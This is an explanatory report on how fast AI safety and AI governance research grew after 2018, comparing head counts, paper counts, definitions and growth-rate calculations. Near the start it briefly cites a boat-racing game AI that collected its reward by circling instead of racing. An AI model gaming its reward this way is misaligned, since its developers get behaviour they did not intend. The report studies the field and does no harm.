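# How fast AI safety and AI governance research grew after 2018

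## AI safety and governance research in 2018, and how growth is measured

Technical AI safety research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems behave as intended and how to detect when they do not. It includes interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model; alignment training, which pushes a model's behaviour towards what its developers want; and tests for dangerous capabilities. AI governance research concerns the laws, institutions, standards and company practices that shape how people build and use AI. Both fields existed before 2018 but were still tiny that year, and they have since grown many times over. It is hard to say exactly how many times, because people have counted different things, often starting from a few dozen researchers or fewer.

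In *AI Governance*, a research agenda for the younger of the two fields, Allan Dafoe (2018) assigned the technical questions of how to build AI to safety, and the institutions and contexts around it to governance. In one of his examples, an AI system in a boat-racing game collected its reward by driving in circles. How to write an objective that rules this out is a safety question, while whether companies in a hurry will take the time to get it right is a governance question. Dafoe thought the danger from misaligned systems would be much greater if companies and countries were racing to develop AI, since safety work plausibly takes time and money. His agenda concentrated on extreme risks and covered the technical landscape (what AI can do and how fast it is improving), the politics among firms, governments and publics, and the institutions that people would ideally create.

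### Who did the work

In 2014 two organisations did almost all AI safety work: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit founded in 2000, and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, founded in 2005. The best picture of the field just before 2018 comes from AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post by Seb Farquhar. He found more than 50 organisations with an explicit AI safety programme in 2016, but the research teams were very small. MIRI had the largest, with seven research fellows at the end of that year. Google DeepMind probably had three or four full-time equivalents (FTEs, where two half-time researchers count as one). He guessed 0.5 to 1.5 FTEs for OpenAI and Google Brain. The DeepMind estimate was based on anecdotes about hiring, which the company had not confirmed.

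University centres were starting up alongside these teams. The *Timeline of AI safety* has the Center for Human-Compatible AI launching in 2016, and the Stanford Center for AI Safety in 2018, the year that also brought the Alignment Forum, a website where safety researchers post and discuss their work. In May 2018 three researchers at the Australian National University, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, set out to give an accessible and current collection of references for the whole subject, which they still called an "emerging field". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the breadth of human ability.)

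Governance research was further behind. In the podcast interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Dafoe recalled people at a 2017 conference saying that the subject was where AI safety had been two years earlier. He directed the new Centre for the Governance of AI, part of the Future of Humanity Institute, and said that "almost a dozen" people there were working on the problem. The centre's annual report (GovAI, 2018) lists a core team of five full-time researchers plus a network of affiliates, who probably account for the difference. It described the field as "in its infancy". According to Dafoe's agenda, a newcomer to governance could get up to speed in several months, whereas researchers in a mature field need years of reading and trial and error before they can contribute.

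A much larger institution followed in January 2019. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* records a grant of $55 million over five years to launch the centre (CSET) under Jason Matheny, a former head of the US intelligence community's research agency. Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, wanted policymakers to have better advice on AI and security. Georgetown University called CSET the largest US centre on AI policy in the title of its announcement, *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*.

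### Why people wanted a count

Much of the early counting came from people deciding where to work or give. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with social impact, compared problems by the value of one more person working on them. Its article *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* divides that value into three factors: scale (the good done by solving the problem), solvability (how much of the problem a given percentage increase in resources would solve) and neglectedness (how large a percentage increase one more person represents). Only neglectedness depends directly on the size of the field. Adding one person to a field of N people increases the effort by 1/N, which is 1% for a field of 100 and 0.1% for a field of 1,000.

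This assumes diminishing returns. People take the best opportunities first, so later arrivals achieve less, and 80,000 Hours thought that returns most likely diminish logarithmically. If total progress is k × ln N, where N is the number of researchers and k is a constant, then one more person adds about k/N. One more person therefore adds a tenth as much in a field of 1,000 as in a field of 100. McAleese (2022), in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, gave the same reason for counting researchers, which is that the value of extra work is proportional to how neglected an area is.

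The scoring system distinguished head counts only by factors of ten. A problem with 100 full-time staff, or $10 million of annual spending, scored 8 for neglectedness; one with 1,000 staff or $100 million scored 6, and two points meant a tenfold difference in value. An 80,000 Hours profile of AI risk by Wiblin scored the problem 8 out of 12 based on $10 million of annual funding, and estimated that fewer than 100 people worked on it. Whether the true number was 40 or 90 hardly mattered for the score, but it greatly affects a growth rate, and people have since used these rough figures as starting points for growth rates.

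*Against neglectedness*, an essay on the 80,000 Hours framework, disputed this reasoning. It argued that some problems yield almost all their value only once they are fully solved, and that safe AI may be one of them. If a breakthrough needs a fixed amount of work, the hundredth researcher contributes as much as the first, so a crowded field is no reason to stay away. The essay also argued that a small number of unusual people make most of the progress, so a person's fit with a problem can matter more than the size of the field. On that view, a head count is a poor guide to what the field can do, even if it is a good measure of growth.

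Another criticism, made by the pseudonymous technicalities in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, was that the small totals left out academics in neighbouring areas, such as those who make models robust to noise or easier to inspect. 80,000 Hours had left them out on purpose. It counted only "direct effort", meaning work by groups consciously aimed at the problem, and tried to allow for the rest when scoring solvability. That is defensible for choosing a career, but it can overstate growth, because an academic who starts to describe existing work as AI safety joins the count without doing any new research.

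### Rates and doubling times

Authors state growth variously as a total percentage, a multiple, an annual rate or a doubling time. Two formulas convert between them:

annual growth rate = (end / start)^(1/years) − 1

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + annual growth rate)

The number of AI safety papers rose by 312% between 2018 and 2023, according to the published figure. The final number was therefore 4.12 times the starting number. The fifth root of 4.12 is 1.327, which gives an annual growth rate of about 33%. At that rate, the number of papers doubles about every 2.5 years (ln 2 / ln 1.327 = 0.693 / 0.283).

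The annual growth rate is easy to miscalculate. Dividing 312% by five gives 62% a year, but growth at that rate would compound to more than elevenfold over five years. Treating the 312% increase as a factor of 3.12 gives 26%, which is too low. The period from 2018 to 2023 covers six calendar years but only five annual steps, so using six gives 27%, which is also too low.

The formula also leaves out the years in between. A field that published 100 papers in every year from 2018 to 2022 and then 412 in 2023 would have the same 33% annual growth rate as one that grew steadily from 100 to 412. This matters for any period that spans the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, when public attention to AI jumped. Moving the final year by one can change the rate considerably, so a single annual rate is safest as a summary when someone has also checked the yearly counts.

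### What the rate describes

Growth in AI safety research can be measured as a level, such as the number of safety papers or researchers, or as a share, which is safety work as a percentage of a larger total such as all AI papers. When the level grows at rate g and the larger total at rate h, the share grows at (1 + g)/(1 + h) − 1. For example, if safety papers grow by 33% a year, their share rises by about 11% a year when all AI papers grow by 20% a year, but shrinks by about 5% a year when all AI papers grow by 40%. In both cases, the number of safety papers quadruples in five years.

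Safety research can therefore grow quickly while its share of all AI work shrinks. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* describes roughly this situation, with safety work growing very fast and the AI industry growing even faster in both money and staff. The share is hard to measure because it depends on what the larger total includes. In 2022 Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours compared about 100 safety researchers with more than 100,000 people working on AI capabilities, a ratio of one to a thousand. McAleese thought the capabilities figure was far too high because he would count only people who advance the state of the art.

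Some measures are stocks, such as the number of people employed on a given date, and others are flows, such as the papers published or grants awarded in a year. Most of DeepMind's safety researchers at the end of 2016 had only just joined, so a count that December would have found a team of three or four that had so far done little work together. Near the end of 2018, MIRI announced that it would keep its research private by default, which could cut its papers to almost nothing and make the field appear to shrink in publication counts, even if no one left.

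Grants are especially prone to this kind of distortion. CSET's $55 million launch grant falls entirely in 2019 if counted by award date, but comes to $11 million a year if spread evenly over its five-year term. Farquhar tried to count money when the work took place, which produces a smoother series than a funder's list of awards. Cumulative totals, such as all papers to date, are smoother still, but they would keep rising even if research had nearly stopped.

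### The trouble with small starting figures

According to the 80,000 Hours fieldbuilding article, "only a few dozen" people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand did by 2025. 80,000 Hours describes this as growth of 3000% over eight years, which is a factor of 31, or about 54% a year. The 2017 estimate comes from Todd and the 2022 and 2025 estimates come from McAleese, so the growth figure compares estimates by different people.

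"A few dozen" is imprecise. Todd's figure for 2017, as McAleese reports it, was about 30, and Wiblin's profile gave a figure of under 100. If we hold the final figure at exactly 1,000 and change only the starting figure, we get the following results.

| People in 2017 | Total growth by 2025 | Annual growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 4,067% | 59% | 1.5 years |
| 30 | 3,233% | 55% | 1.6 years |
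| 50 | 1,900% | 45% | 1.9 years |
| 100 | 900% | 33% | 2.4 years |

A more careful count of the field in 2025 would not show which of these rows is right. The starting figures in the first and last rows differ by 76 people, fewer than one in ten of the later field, but this difference raises total growth from 900% to over 4,000%. The annual rate changes less because it spreads the error over eight years. If the true starting figure is twice the assumed one, the yearly growth factor (1 plus the annual rate) will be too high by a factor of 2^(1/8), or about 9%. Over two years, the same error makes it about 41% too high. Growth rates are least reliable for short periods that begin with very small teams.

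Definitions distort growth figures as much as bad data does. The Centre for the Governance of AI had five full-time researchers in 2018 or almost a dozen people, depending on who is counted. If it had later reached 20, it would have grown by 300% from the lower figure or about 80% from the higher. Even with a perfect count, single events cause large percentage changes because the base is small. Two hires enlarge a team of five by 40%. CSET's $11 million a year slightly exceeded the $10 million that Wiblin's profile gave as annual funding for the entire problem, so one funder's decision could double the field's recorded funding. Whether CSET should count in full is debatable. A commenter on McAleese's post objected that it does not focus on AI safety and that only a few of its researchers belonged in the count.

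High percentage growth from a low base is also a poor predictor of future growth. Another eight years at 55% a year would turn 1,000 people into more than 30,000. That is possible, but it would require recruiting about 32,000 people, compared with fewer than 1,000 in the previous eight years. The earlier growth is little evidence of whether anyone could find, train and pay that many.

Three questions remain. How fast did the field grow, when the first and last figures use the same definition and method? Was that faster or slower than expected, including by people in the field who had made forecasts? Was the growth in researchers, papers, money, or the ability to produce results that other researchers can build on?

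## What counts as AI safety research

People have decided what counts as AI safety research in four ways. Counting by purpose includes only work meant to reduce existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or some other permanent catastrophe. Counting by employer includes everyone at a listed organisation. Counting by topic usually involves a classifier, a program that sorts papers by subject, regardless of their authors' aims. Counting by self-description includes people who call their own work safety.

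Counts of AI safety papers can differ widely because they define safety differently. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used keywords and a language model to sort conference papers into safety and ethics, and counted robustness as safety. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a classifier on many of the same papers, with a narrower definition centred on highly capable systems and catastrophic risk. Of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety, only 27% met the narrower definition. Most of the others were classed as reliability or general machine learning.

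### A definition by topic and a definition by purpose

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that publishes data on technology research, uses a deliberately broad definition of AI safety research. It counts research mainly about making AI do its intended job in real-world use with as little unintended harm as possible. That includes robustness (whether a system keeps working on unusual or hostile inputs), explainability, alignment with human values and intentions, unwanted bias, and monitoring and control. The link to safety has to be direct, so a paper on improving AI's general accuracy probably does not qualify, even though accuracy helps robustness.

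ETO leaves out arguments about what fairness should mean, most work on privacy-preserving machine learning, and research agendas. Public policy papers are also less likely to qualify. ETO would therefore exclude Dafoe's governance agenda, but it would count a paper showing that a lender's algorithm discriminates by race.

Riedel and Deibel (2020), in *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, used a much narrower definition. They collected research on the safety of transformative AI (TAI), roughly AI powerful enough to reshape society, partly to help donors assess the organisations producing the research. A paper had to be directly motivated by the challenge of making TAI turn out well, and had to contribute something substantive. They excluded papers that researchers would probably have written without that concern. Papers did not have to mention TAI, because the subject would have seemed too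 weird in some institutions.

The two definitions lead to very different estimates of the field's size. Riedel and Deibel found about 360 formal papers from safety organisations for 2016 to 2020, while ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 articles for 2018 to 2023.

### How reliably people can apply them

ETO staff labelled 2,806 articles by hand from their titles and abstracts, and other researchers independently relabelled 256 of them. According to ETO's *Documentation* for its database of articles, the two sets of labels agreed 75% of the time. The classifier trained on these articles had a precision of 73.1% (the share of articles it flagged that people had also labelled as safety) and a recall of 79.8% (the share of articles people had labelled as safety that it flagged).

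For every 1,000 real safety articles, those rates imply 798 correct finds, 202 misses and about 294 false alarms. The resulting count is 1,092, only 9% too high, because the misses and false alarms nearly cancel. But more than a quarter of the counted articles would not be safety research by ETO's definition.

A paper's purpose is harder to judge than its topic. *RAFT* (Alex, Lifland and colleagues, 2021) is a set of eleven text-sorting tasks for language models, one of which is to predict Riedel and Deibel's labels. A perfect score on that task is 1, and always giving the more common answer earns 0.344. Crowd workers scored 0.609, compared with their average of 0.735 across all eleven tasks. GPT-3, a leading language model of the time, scored 0.656 on the safety task.

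Today's models read far better than GPT-3, but they cannot recover a motive that a paper leaves out. Silva and Oduro had two recent models judge whether safety or ethics was a main goal of each paper or a side note. The models agreed on 85% of papers, but they would often have agreed by chance, since they judged it a main goal in most papers. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.46, compared with 0.89 for the initial sorting by topic. Another statistic, less sensitive to lopsided labels, was 0.79. Silva and Oduro still call the main-goal label the weakest in their study.

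When researchers' motives are unclear, their employer can influence whether their work is counted as safety research. A researcher commenting on Riedel and Deibel's post noted that they had included a robustness paper by Dan Hendrycks with DeepMind co-authors, but left out another of his from the same year that had no DeepMind co-authors and four times the citations. Riedel agreed that judging motivation could favour well-known safety organisations and, when asked about consistency, said that most of DeepMind's similar papers should probably be excluded too.

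Counting by employer means judging the purpose of each organisation instead of each paper. *AI Safety World*, a map of the field, requires each entry to have reducing existential risk from AI as a goal and, with some exceptions, to have produced at least one output towards it. This is much quicker than judging thousands of papers, but it gives a very different picture of who does the research. On ETO's *AI safety* page, the leading institutions for 2019 to 2024 are Carnegie Mellon University, with 646 articles, and Tsinghua University, with 588. Neither exists to reduce existential risk, and nor do IBM, with 241 articles, or the engineering company Bosch, with 93.

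### Four hard cases

The table shows whether work near the edge of the field falls inside each boundary. An "LLM researcher" is someone who studies large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

| Case | By purpose | By employer | By topic | By self-description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A study of racial bias in credit scoring | Out | Out, unless the authors work at a listed organisation | In for ETO; ethics for Silva and Oduro | Usually out, since the authors would probably call it fairness |
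| A robustness paper by someone who has never heard of existential risk | Out | Usually out | In for ETO; in for Silva and Oduro only if it concerns language models or agents | Depends on the author's wording |
| A university "LLM researcher" who spends half the week on alignment | Half a person, if the aim is to reduce existential risk | Usually zero | The alignment papers are in and the others are out | Zero |
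| Training a model from human feedback | Depends on why the authors did it | In at a listed organisation | Usually in for both | Varies |

A simple list of employers miscounts a researcher who works half-time on AI safety. It counts them as zero if their university group is missing and as one if it is included, when the correct count is half. Leaving out 200 such researchers at unlisted groups would undercount the field by 100 full-time equivalents. Counting papers by topic handles this case better because it can separate a researcher's alignment papers from the rest.

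Training from human feedback is hard to classify for a different reason. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind people prefer. This can make a system do more of what its users intend, which is alignment by most definitions, but it also makes a better product. Much of the work would fail Riedel and Deibel's test because a company with no interest in existential risk would still have good reason to do it.

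Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, faced the same problem with an older literature. They used citation links to group papers on robustness, interpretability and reward learning, in which a system learns its goal from people instead of having a programmer specify it. They found reward learning an awkward fit for AI safety because much of it seemed to have other aims, such as making robots more responsive to individual users. They were especially unsure about research on robots that copy human demonstrations, but decided to include it. That decision noticeably changed the size of the field, because the group in which such papers were the majority held 2,252 of their 15,197 papers, or 15%.

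### How the boundary affects growth

Suppose the field truly contains N papers or people, and a count has coverage c, the fraction of them that it includes. Leaving false alarms aside, the count is c × N. Between a start year (0) and an end year (1), it grows by a factor of:

(c₁ × N₁) / (c₀ × N₀) = (c₁ / c₀) × (N₁ / N₀)

If a count covers a constant share of the field, c₁/c₀ equals 1 and the measured growth rate is correct. For example, a count that always misses three-quarters of the field would show growth from 100 people to 400 when the field actually grew from 400 to 1,600. The count is far too low, but it correctly shows that the field quadrupled.

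Suppose a count's coverage of the field rises from 40% to 80% while the field doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 papers. The count quadruples from 400 to 1,600. Over five years, that is apparent growth of 32% a year, when the field grew by 15% a year. If coverage instead fell from 80% to 40%, the count would be 800 in both years, even though the field had doubled.

Changes in a source's coverage can distort measured growth. A list of employers understates growth if newcomers mostly work elsewhere, and overstates it if compilers add organisations they had overlooked without also correcting the earlier years. *AI Safety World* lists only active organisations, so using it to reconstruct the past would leave out those that had closed, making the field look too small in its early years and its growth too fast. According to ETO's *Documentation* for its Research Almanac, the counts include only articles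 with an English title or abstract. Chinese authors who switch to publishing in English would therefore add to ETO's total without doing any more research.

A fixed rule can also produce drift when the technology changes. Silva and Oduro count work on hostile inputs as safety if the target is a language model, but as reliability if it is a narrow image-recognition model. A researcher who moves from fooling image classifiers to fooling chatbots therefore enters the count while doing much the same work. The rule is reasonable for measuring research on highly capable systems, but it overstates how many researchers are new to this kind of problem.

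Because other AI research is much larger than safety research, even a low rate of false alarms can distort the count of safety papers and its apparent growth. For example, a classifier might find 80% of safety papers and wrongly flag 1% of other AI papers. Given 100,000 AI papers, of which 2,000 are about safety, it would count 1,600 real safety papers and 980 false ones, for a total of 2,580. If other AI research then doubled while safety research stayed the same size, the false alarms would rise to 1,960 and the total to 3,560, an increase of 38%.

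ETO gives only overall precision and recall figures for its classifier, not figures for each year, so these figures cannot rule out this kind of drift. Some of the rules used to label the classifier's training articles were also based on publication year. If these rules made recent articles more likely to receive the safety label, the classifier itself may have added to the measured growth. Hand-labelling a random sample from the first year and another from the last would show how large the problem is.

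### Relabelling

Researchers may also start to call existing work "safety" once the word attracts money or attention. Suppose conferences accept 500 robustness papers every year. If researchers label 50 of their papers "safety" in the first year and 250 in the fifth, a count based on these labels grows fivefold with no additional research.

This need not be dishonest. A commenter on *Beware safety washing*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, described a researcher who takes misalignment seriously but thinks the arguments for existential risk are flimsy and works on harms from existing systems. The commenter shared that view and knew many others who did. Such people can fairly call their work "safety" research, whether or not they used the word in 2018. Others may have avoided the word earlier for the reason Riedel and Deibel gave, that talk of transformative AI seemed weird at their institutions.

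If the relabelled work belonged in the field all along, relabelling raises coverage, which makes the latest level more accurate but the growth rate less accurate. If the work did not belong, both figures are too high. Topic classifiers only partly prevent these errors, because Silva and Oduro's model and the ETO staff who labelled articles both worked from titles and abstracts, where authors choose how to present their research. A purpose test has a similar weakness. Riedel admitted that a paper's explicit talk of transformative AI could make a non-expert see a stronger connection than existed.

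No one has measured how much of the recorded growth comes from relabelling. One could estimate this by following a fixed group of authors and comparing their methods, as well as their abstracts, before and after they started calling their work AI safety.

### A broad boundary or a narrow one

The main argument for a broad boundary is that a technique works just as well whatever its inventor's motives. The researcher who criticised Riedel and Deibel's database cited verification, which aims to prove that a neural network will behave within set limits. MIRI had discussed its value for safety, but academic papers made it a promising line of research. The critic suspected that if MIRI had worked on verification and made little progress, the database would have included MIRI's papers and left out the successful academic ones. Riedel's answer was to exclude both, which is consistent but makes the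 database a poor guide to what researchers in the field know.

People who prefer a narrow boundary can reply that they use the number for a different purpose, which is to help donors and job seekers see where more effort would make a difference. Research that would happen anyway is weak evidence about that. The critic thought it too strict to exclude such research, since that would also exclude most of DeepMind's papers in the database. Still, a large total can hide nearly empty areas. Even among the 2,182 papers that Silva and Oduro counted as safety under a narrow definition, only 28 were mainly about controlling untrusted models, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability tests or biological risk. A tenfold increase in such work would barely change a count as broad as ETO's.

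A narrow definition of AI safety has drawbacks beyond its effect on the statistics. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the borders of a discipline affect which researchers the public regards as experts and who takes part in political debate. Silva and Oduro are more critical, arguing that the prevailing definition treats racial harm as mere bias and reserves the language of catastrophe for other dangers. Some papers in their study found that toxicity filters and alignment training harmed speakers of African American English. These findings were presented as ethics, although the harm came from techniques meant to make AI safer.

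That is a good reason to change who gets funded and heard, but it does not make a narrow count inaccurate. Silva and Oduro chose the narrow definition because it determines which risks AI companies must act on under their own safety policies.

Growth can be measured with either a narrow or a broad definition of safety research, as long as the definition stays fixed, but mixing the two can produce a false trend. Toner and Acharya searched only three areas, and their figures implied that safety made up less than 1% of AI research. ETO later put the share at about 2%, but it also counted bias, monitoring and much else. Comparing the two figures could therefore wrongly suggest that safety's share at least doubled within a few years.

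## Counting people in technical safety research

Nearly all the public evidence on how many people do technical AI safety research comes from two spreadsheets by one person, Stephen McAleese, who published his counts in forum posts in autumn 2022 and September 2025. Using broadly the same method each time, he listed organisations, estimated how many full-time equivalents at each one worked on technical safety, and added up the estimates. He then used the organisations' founding dates to estimate the field's size in earlier years. He listed governance and advocacy groups separately.

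### The two counts

In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, McAleese counted anyone working to reduce existential risk from AI, including scientists, engineers and analysts. He trusted staff lists on organisations' websites most, followed by people who worked there, the number of authors on their publications, and LinkedIn. The 22 rows in his table add up to 277 full-time equivalents, which he rounded to 300.

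The largest row in McAleese's list, with 80 people, is "Other". It covers people who had posted on the Alignment Forum but did not work at any organisation on the list, such as independent researchers, graduate students and trainees. He first used a cruder figure for the Forum, but changed it after a commenter pointed out that four or five of that year's leading authors were already counted under their employers.

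McAleese got his range of 99 to 558 by adding up the low estimates for every row and then the high ones. The true total would be near either end only if he had erred in the same direction in almost every row. If his errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the 95% range would be roughly 200 to 375. Neither range accounts for groups he missed.

McAleese's figure of 300 was higher than the others he collected. He found Benjamin Todd's estimates of 30 people in 2017 and 100 in 2022, a Vox article's estimate of about 50 for 2020, a presentation's estimate of fewer than 100 for 2021, and estimates of 150 and 100 to 200 in two forum posts from 2022. Todd later settled on 300 as well, but thought it more likely to be too high than too low. Estimates for 2022 therefore differed by a factor of three, which is more than the growth McAleese later measured over the next three years.

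80,000 Hours had used a database called AI Watch to estimate that 300 people worked in the field in 2022, including those in governance. A commenter on McAleese's post found that the database lacked several well-known researchers and entire organisations. In January 2023, 80,000 Hours raised its estimate to 400, with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000. About three-quarters of them, again about 300 people, did technical research. 80,000 Hours also guessed, with little confidence, that another 800 people worked in complementary roles, which would have tripled the total.

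For *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), McAleese searched for organisations with Google and an AI research tool, then visited their websites. He estimated each organisation's FTEs from team pages, LinkedIn and published work, calling each estimate "an intuitive guess", and this time gave no ranges. He first reported 620 active FTEs at 68 organisations. A reader then noticed that Apart Research, which runs research sprints and fellowships, appeared twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. McAleese replaced the two rows with one of 30, and the corrected post gives 604 FTEs at 67 organisations. The rows in the corrected table add up to 604, but only 66 of the organisations are active.

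Growth from 277 to 604 in three years is 30% a year. Starting from the rounded figure of 300 gives 26%, and ending at the uncorrected 620 gives 27% to 31%, depending on the starting figure. But in 2025, McAleese himself published a growth rate of 21%.

### Why the published rate is lower

The 21% comes from an exponential curve that McAleese fitted to yearly totals for 2010 to 2025. He had no head counts for most of those years, so he assumed that every organisation had been at its 2025 size since it was founded. He therefore counted 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in every year from 2010, whereas Farquhar estimated that there were three or four at the end of 2016. A reader who had been in the field in 2015 remembered at most 30 people doing this work, while the curve shows about 50. McAleese agreed that his figure was too high.

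In 2022 he had instead assumed that each organisation grew linearly from zero at its founding to its current size, which gave a fitted growth rate of 28% a year since 2000. The next table applies both assumptions to the corrected 2025 list. In the right-hand column, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute reach their full size in 2024, the year McAleese listed them as closing.

| | Every organisation at its listed size since founding | Every organisation growing in a straight line from zero |
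|---|---|---|
| FTEs in 2018 | 134 | 44 |
| FTEs in 2022 | 386 | 132 |
| FTEs in 2025 | 604 | 604 |
| Annual growth rate, 2018 to 2025 | 24% | 45% |

Both columns use the same organisations, founding dates and final total, so the assumption about past sizes alone nearly doubles the growth rate. McAleese's actual count for 2022, 277, falls between the two columns, which suggests the first assumption understates growth and the second overstates it. The second is probably more accurate for 2018, since Todd's estimate for 2017 was about 30.

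The reconstruction cannot show whether growth sped up or slowed. If the field had 134 FTEs in 2018, it grew by 20% a year until 2022 and then accelerated. If it had 44, it grew by 58% a year and then slowed. One commenter compared McAleese's 21% with growth of 30% to 40% a year in AI capabilities research and inferred that safety research was falling behind. The curve is poor evidence for this, though it may be true, because using the direct rate of 26% to 30% would remove most of the difference.

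### Where the increase came from

Comparing the two lists row by row shows how much of the increase comes from new research and how much from better searching. Two groups have different names in the 2025 list. The cooperative AI lab at Carnegie Mellon is listed under its director, Vincent Conitzer, and Sam Bowman's group is listed as the NYU Alignment Research Group.

| | FTEs in 2022 | FTEs in 2025 | Change |
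|---|---|---|---|
| 17 organisations on both lists | 167 | 223 | +56 |
| 20 organisations founded by 2022 but first listed in 2025 | 0 | 143 | +143 |
| 29 organisations founded from 2023 to 2025 | 0 | 238 | +238 |
| 4 organisations that closed or left the list | 30 | 0 | −30 |
| "Other" | 80 | 0 | −80 |
| Total | 277 | 604 | +327 |

The 17 organisations on both lists grew by only 10% a year, and Apart Research accounts for 26 of their 56 additional FTEs. Even this growth is uncertain. For 14 of the 17, the 2025 estimate lies within the range that McAleese gave in 2022, so the change could just be a different guess. He put the Center for Human-Compatible AI at 25 FTEs in 2022 and 10 in 2025, but a member of its staff replied that the 2025 figure was a major undercount and estimated 18.

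The 143 FTEs at older organisations are the hardest to interpret. They include 20 at the Stanford Center for AI Safety, 20 at MATS, which trains new researchers, and 18 at Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley. All three existed in 2022, but McAleese had not listed them. Some of the people may have been in his count anyway, because its "Other" row included MATS trainees and independent researchers. The 2025 list has no such row, though it names two individuals, Steven Byrnes and Roman Yampolskiy.

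One way to deal with this is to leave out "Other" and compare only organisations, which reduces the 2022 list to 197 FTEs. The field then grew by 45% a year if the 20 older organisations had no safety researchers in 2022, by 31% if they were at half their 2025 size, and by 21% if they were already at their 2025 size. The middle figure is almost the same as the direct rate. The direct rate is therefore plausible, but partly because the loss of "Other" offsets some of the additions.

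Another reader noticed that McAleese kept revising his figures for past years upwards. The reader suggested that McAleese was finding people who had already been in the field for years, and that the 2025 count might be too low by 50% to 100%. McAleese replied that he had included more organisations and changed his assumption about past sizes. Both are true, but the row-by-row comparison also supports the reader's suggestion. The older organisations he added in 2025 would have raised the 2022 total for organisations by up to 73%. If the 2025 list misses as large a proportion, the true figure is a little over 1,000 FTEs.

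New organisations made the largest contribution, and there is less doubt that this growth was real. Nearly half of their 238 FTEs are at three of them: the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, with 50; METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, with 31; and Goodfire, an interpretability company, with 29. The British government's decision to create the institute therefore accounts for about a fifth of the staff at new organisations. The founding dates are not perfect. McAleese dated a research group in Prague to 2023, although he had listed it in 2022, so it counts here among the organisations on both lists.

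McAleese counted five organisations founded in 2025, compared with 15 founded in 2024. When a reader suggested that growth was levelling off, he pointed out that it was only September. New groups are also the easiest to miss, because they have had little time to publish anything or put up a staff page.

### Who the list leaves out

McAleese accepted that he had counted people at AI safety organisations as a proxy for the field. Commenters named categories he had missed, including Chinese institutes and academics who work on safety full time without using the label. He had already said in 2024, answering a question from Vaipan on the Effective Altruism Forum, that he suspected academic safety research had grown faster than the new organisations. If so, his list understates the field's growth as well as its size.

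The total also includes people who are not researchers in the ordinary sense. MATS, Constellation and the London Initiative for AI Safety have 48 FTEs between them, and much of their work is training and hosting other people. McAleese defines "researcher" broadly enough to count them, so the total measures the field's workforce better than its research capacity.

The large AI companies are probably the biggest source of error. McAleese put Anthropic at 40 FTEs, Google DeepMind at 30 and OpenAI at 15, partly by estimating how many people it took to produce their research agendas and publications. He tried to count only teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability, and said his estimates might be too low because these companies were growing quickly. One commenter thought DeepMind's team had more than 40 people.

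Independent figures from MATS suggest that McAleese's estimates are too low. In its 2025 call for applications, MATS said that more than 200 of its alumni worked on safety or security at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute, RAND, Redwood Research, METR, Apollo Research "and more". McAleese's estimates of all technical safety staff at the named organisations, except RAND, which is not on his technical list, add up to 195. RAND, the unnamed employers and people in policy roles may explain some of the discrepancy, but probably not all of it, since most safety staff at these organisations did not go through MATS.

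### A count from 2026

The only new head count from 2026 covers company staff and comes from Olson's (2026) March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, she counted about 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees.

McAleese's total for the first three companies, six months earlier, was 85. Olson's count is about four times as high, a difference too large to be the result of six months of hiring. As Mentat points out, Olson did not define a safety role, and the term can cover policy staff and content moderators as well as alignment researchers. The average also combines companies of very different sizes, from about 200 safety staff at OpenAI to two or three at xAI.

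Replacing McAleese's 85 with Olson's 373 would raise McAleese's 2025 total from 604 to 892. That 48% increase would not reflect any hiring, which is a reason not to combine the two series. Olson's count could become a useful starting point if someone repeats it with a published definition, but a single count can't show a growth rate. No one seems to have published a count of the whole field for 2026.

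### Applicants and fellows

Training programmes publish figures more often than employers do. The best documented is MATS, which pairs fellows with experienced researchers for 12 weeks. Ryan Kidd, who helps run it, compared three annual growth rates in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025). Applications to be fellows were growing by a factor of 1.8 and applications to be mentors by 2.2, but "deployed research talent" by only 1.25. At those rates, fellow applications would rise almost sixfold in three years, while the number of working researchers would about double.

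The last of these figures fits a direct rate of 26% to 30% fairly well, but it may not be independent evidence, because Kidd did not explain how he calculated it and had shared data on organisations with McAleese.

The number of applicants to MATS shows how many people want to enter the field, but it would overstate the field's growth because most applicants are not accepted. Kidd wrote in the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders* that MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. For summer 2026, an unsigned analysis of MATS admissions data gives about 2,200 applicants and 120 offers.

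Intake is closer to what a head count measures, but it counts people who join over a period, not people working at a given time. MATS reported 446 fellows over its first four years and had 527 alumni by May 2026. These totals are cumulative, and each fellowship is short. A cohort of 120 people working for 12 weeks does about 28 years of full-time work, so it should add about 28 full-time equivalents (FTEs) to an annual average, not 120.

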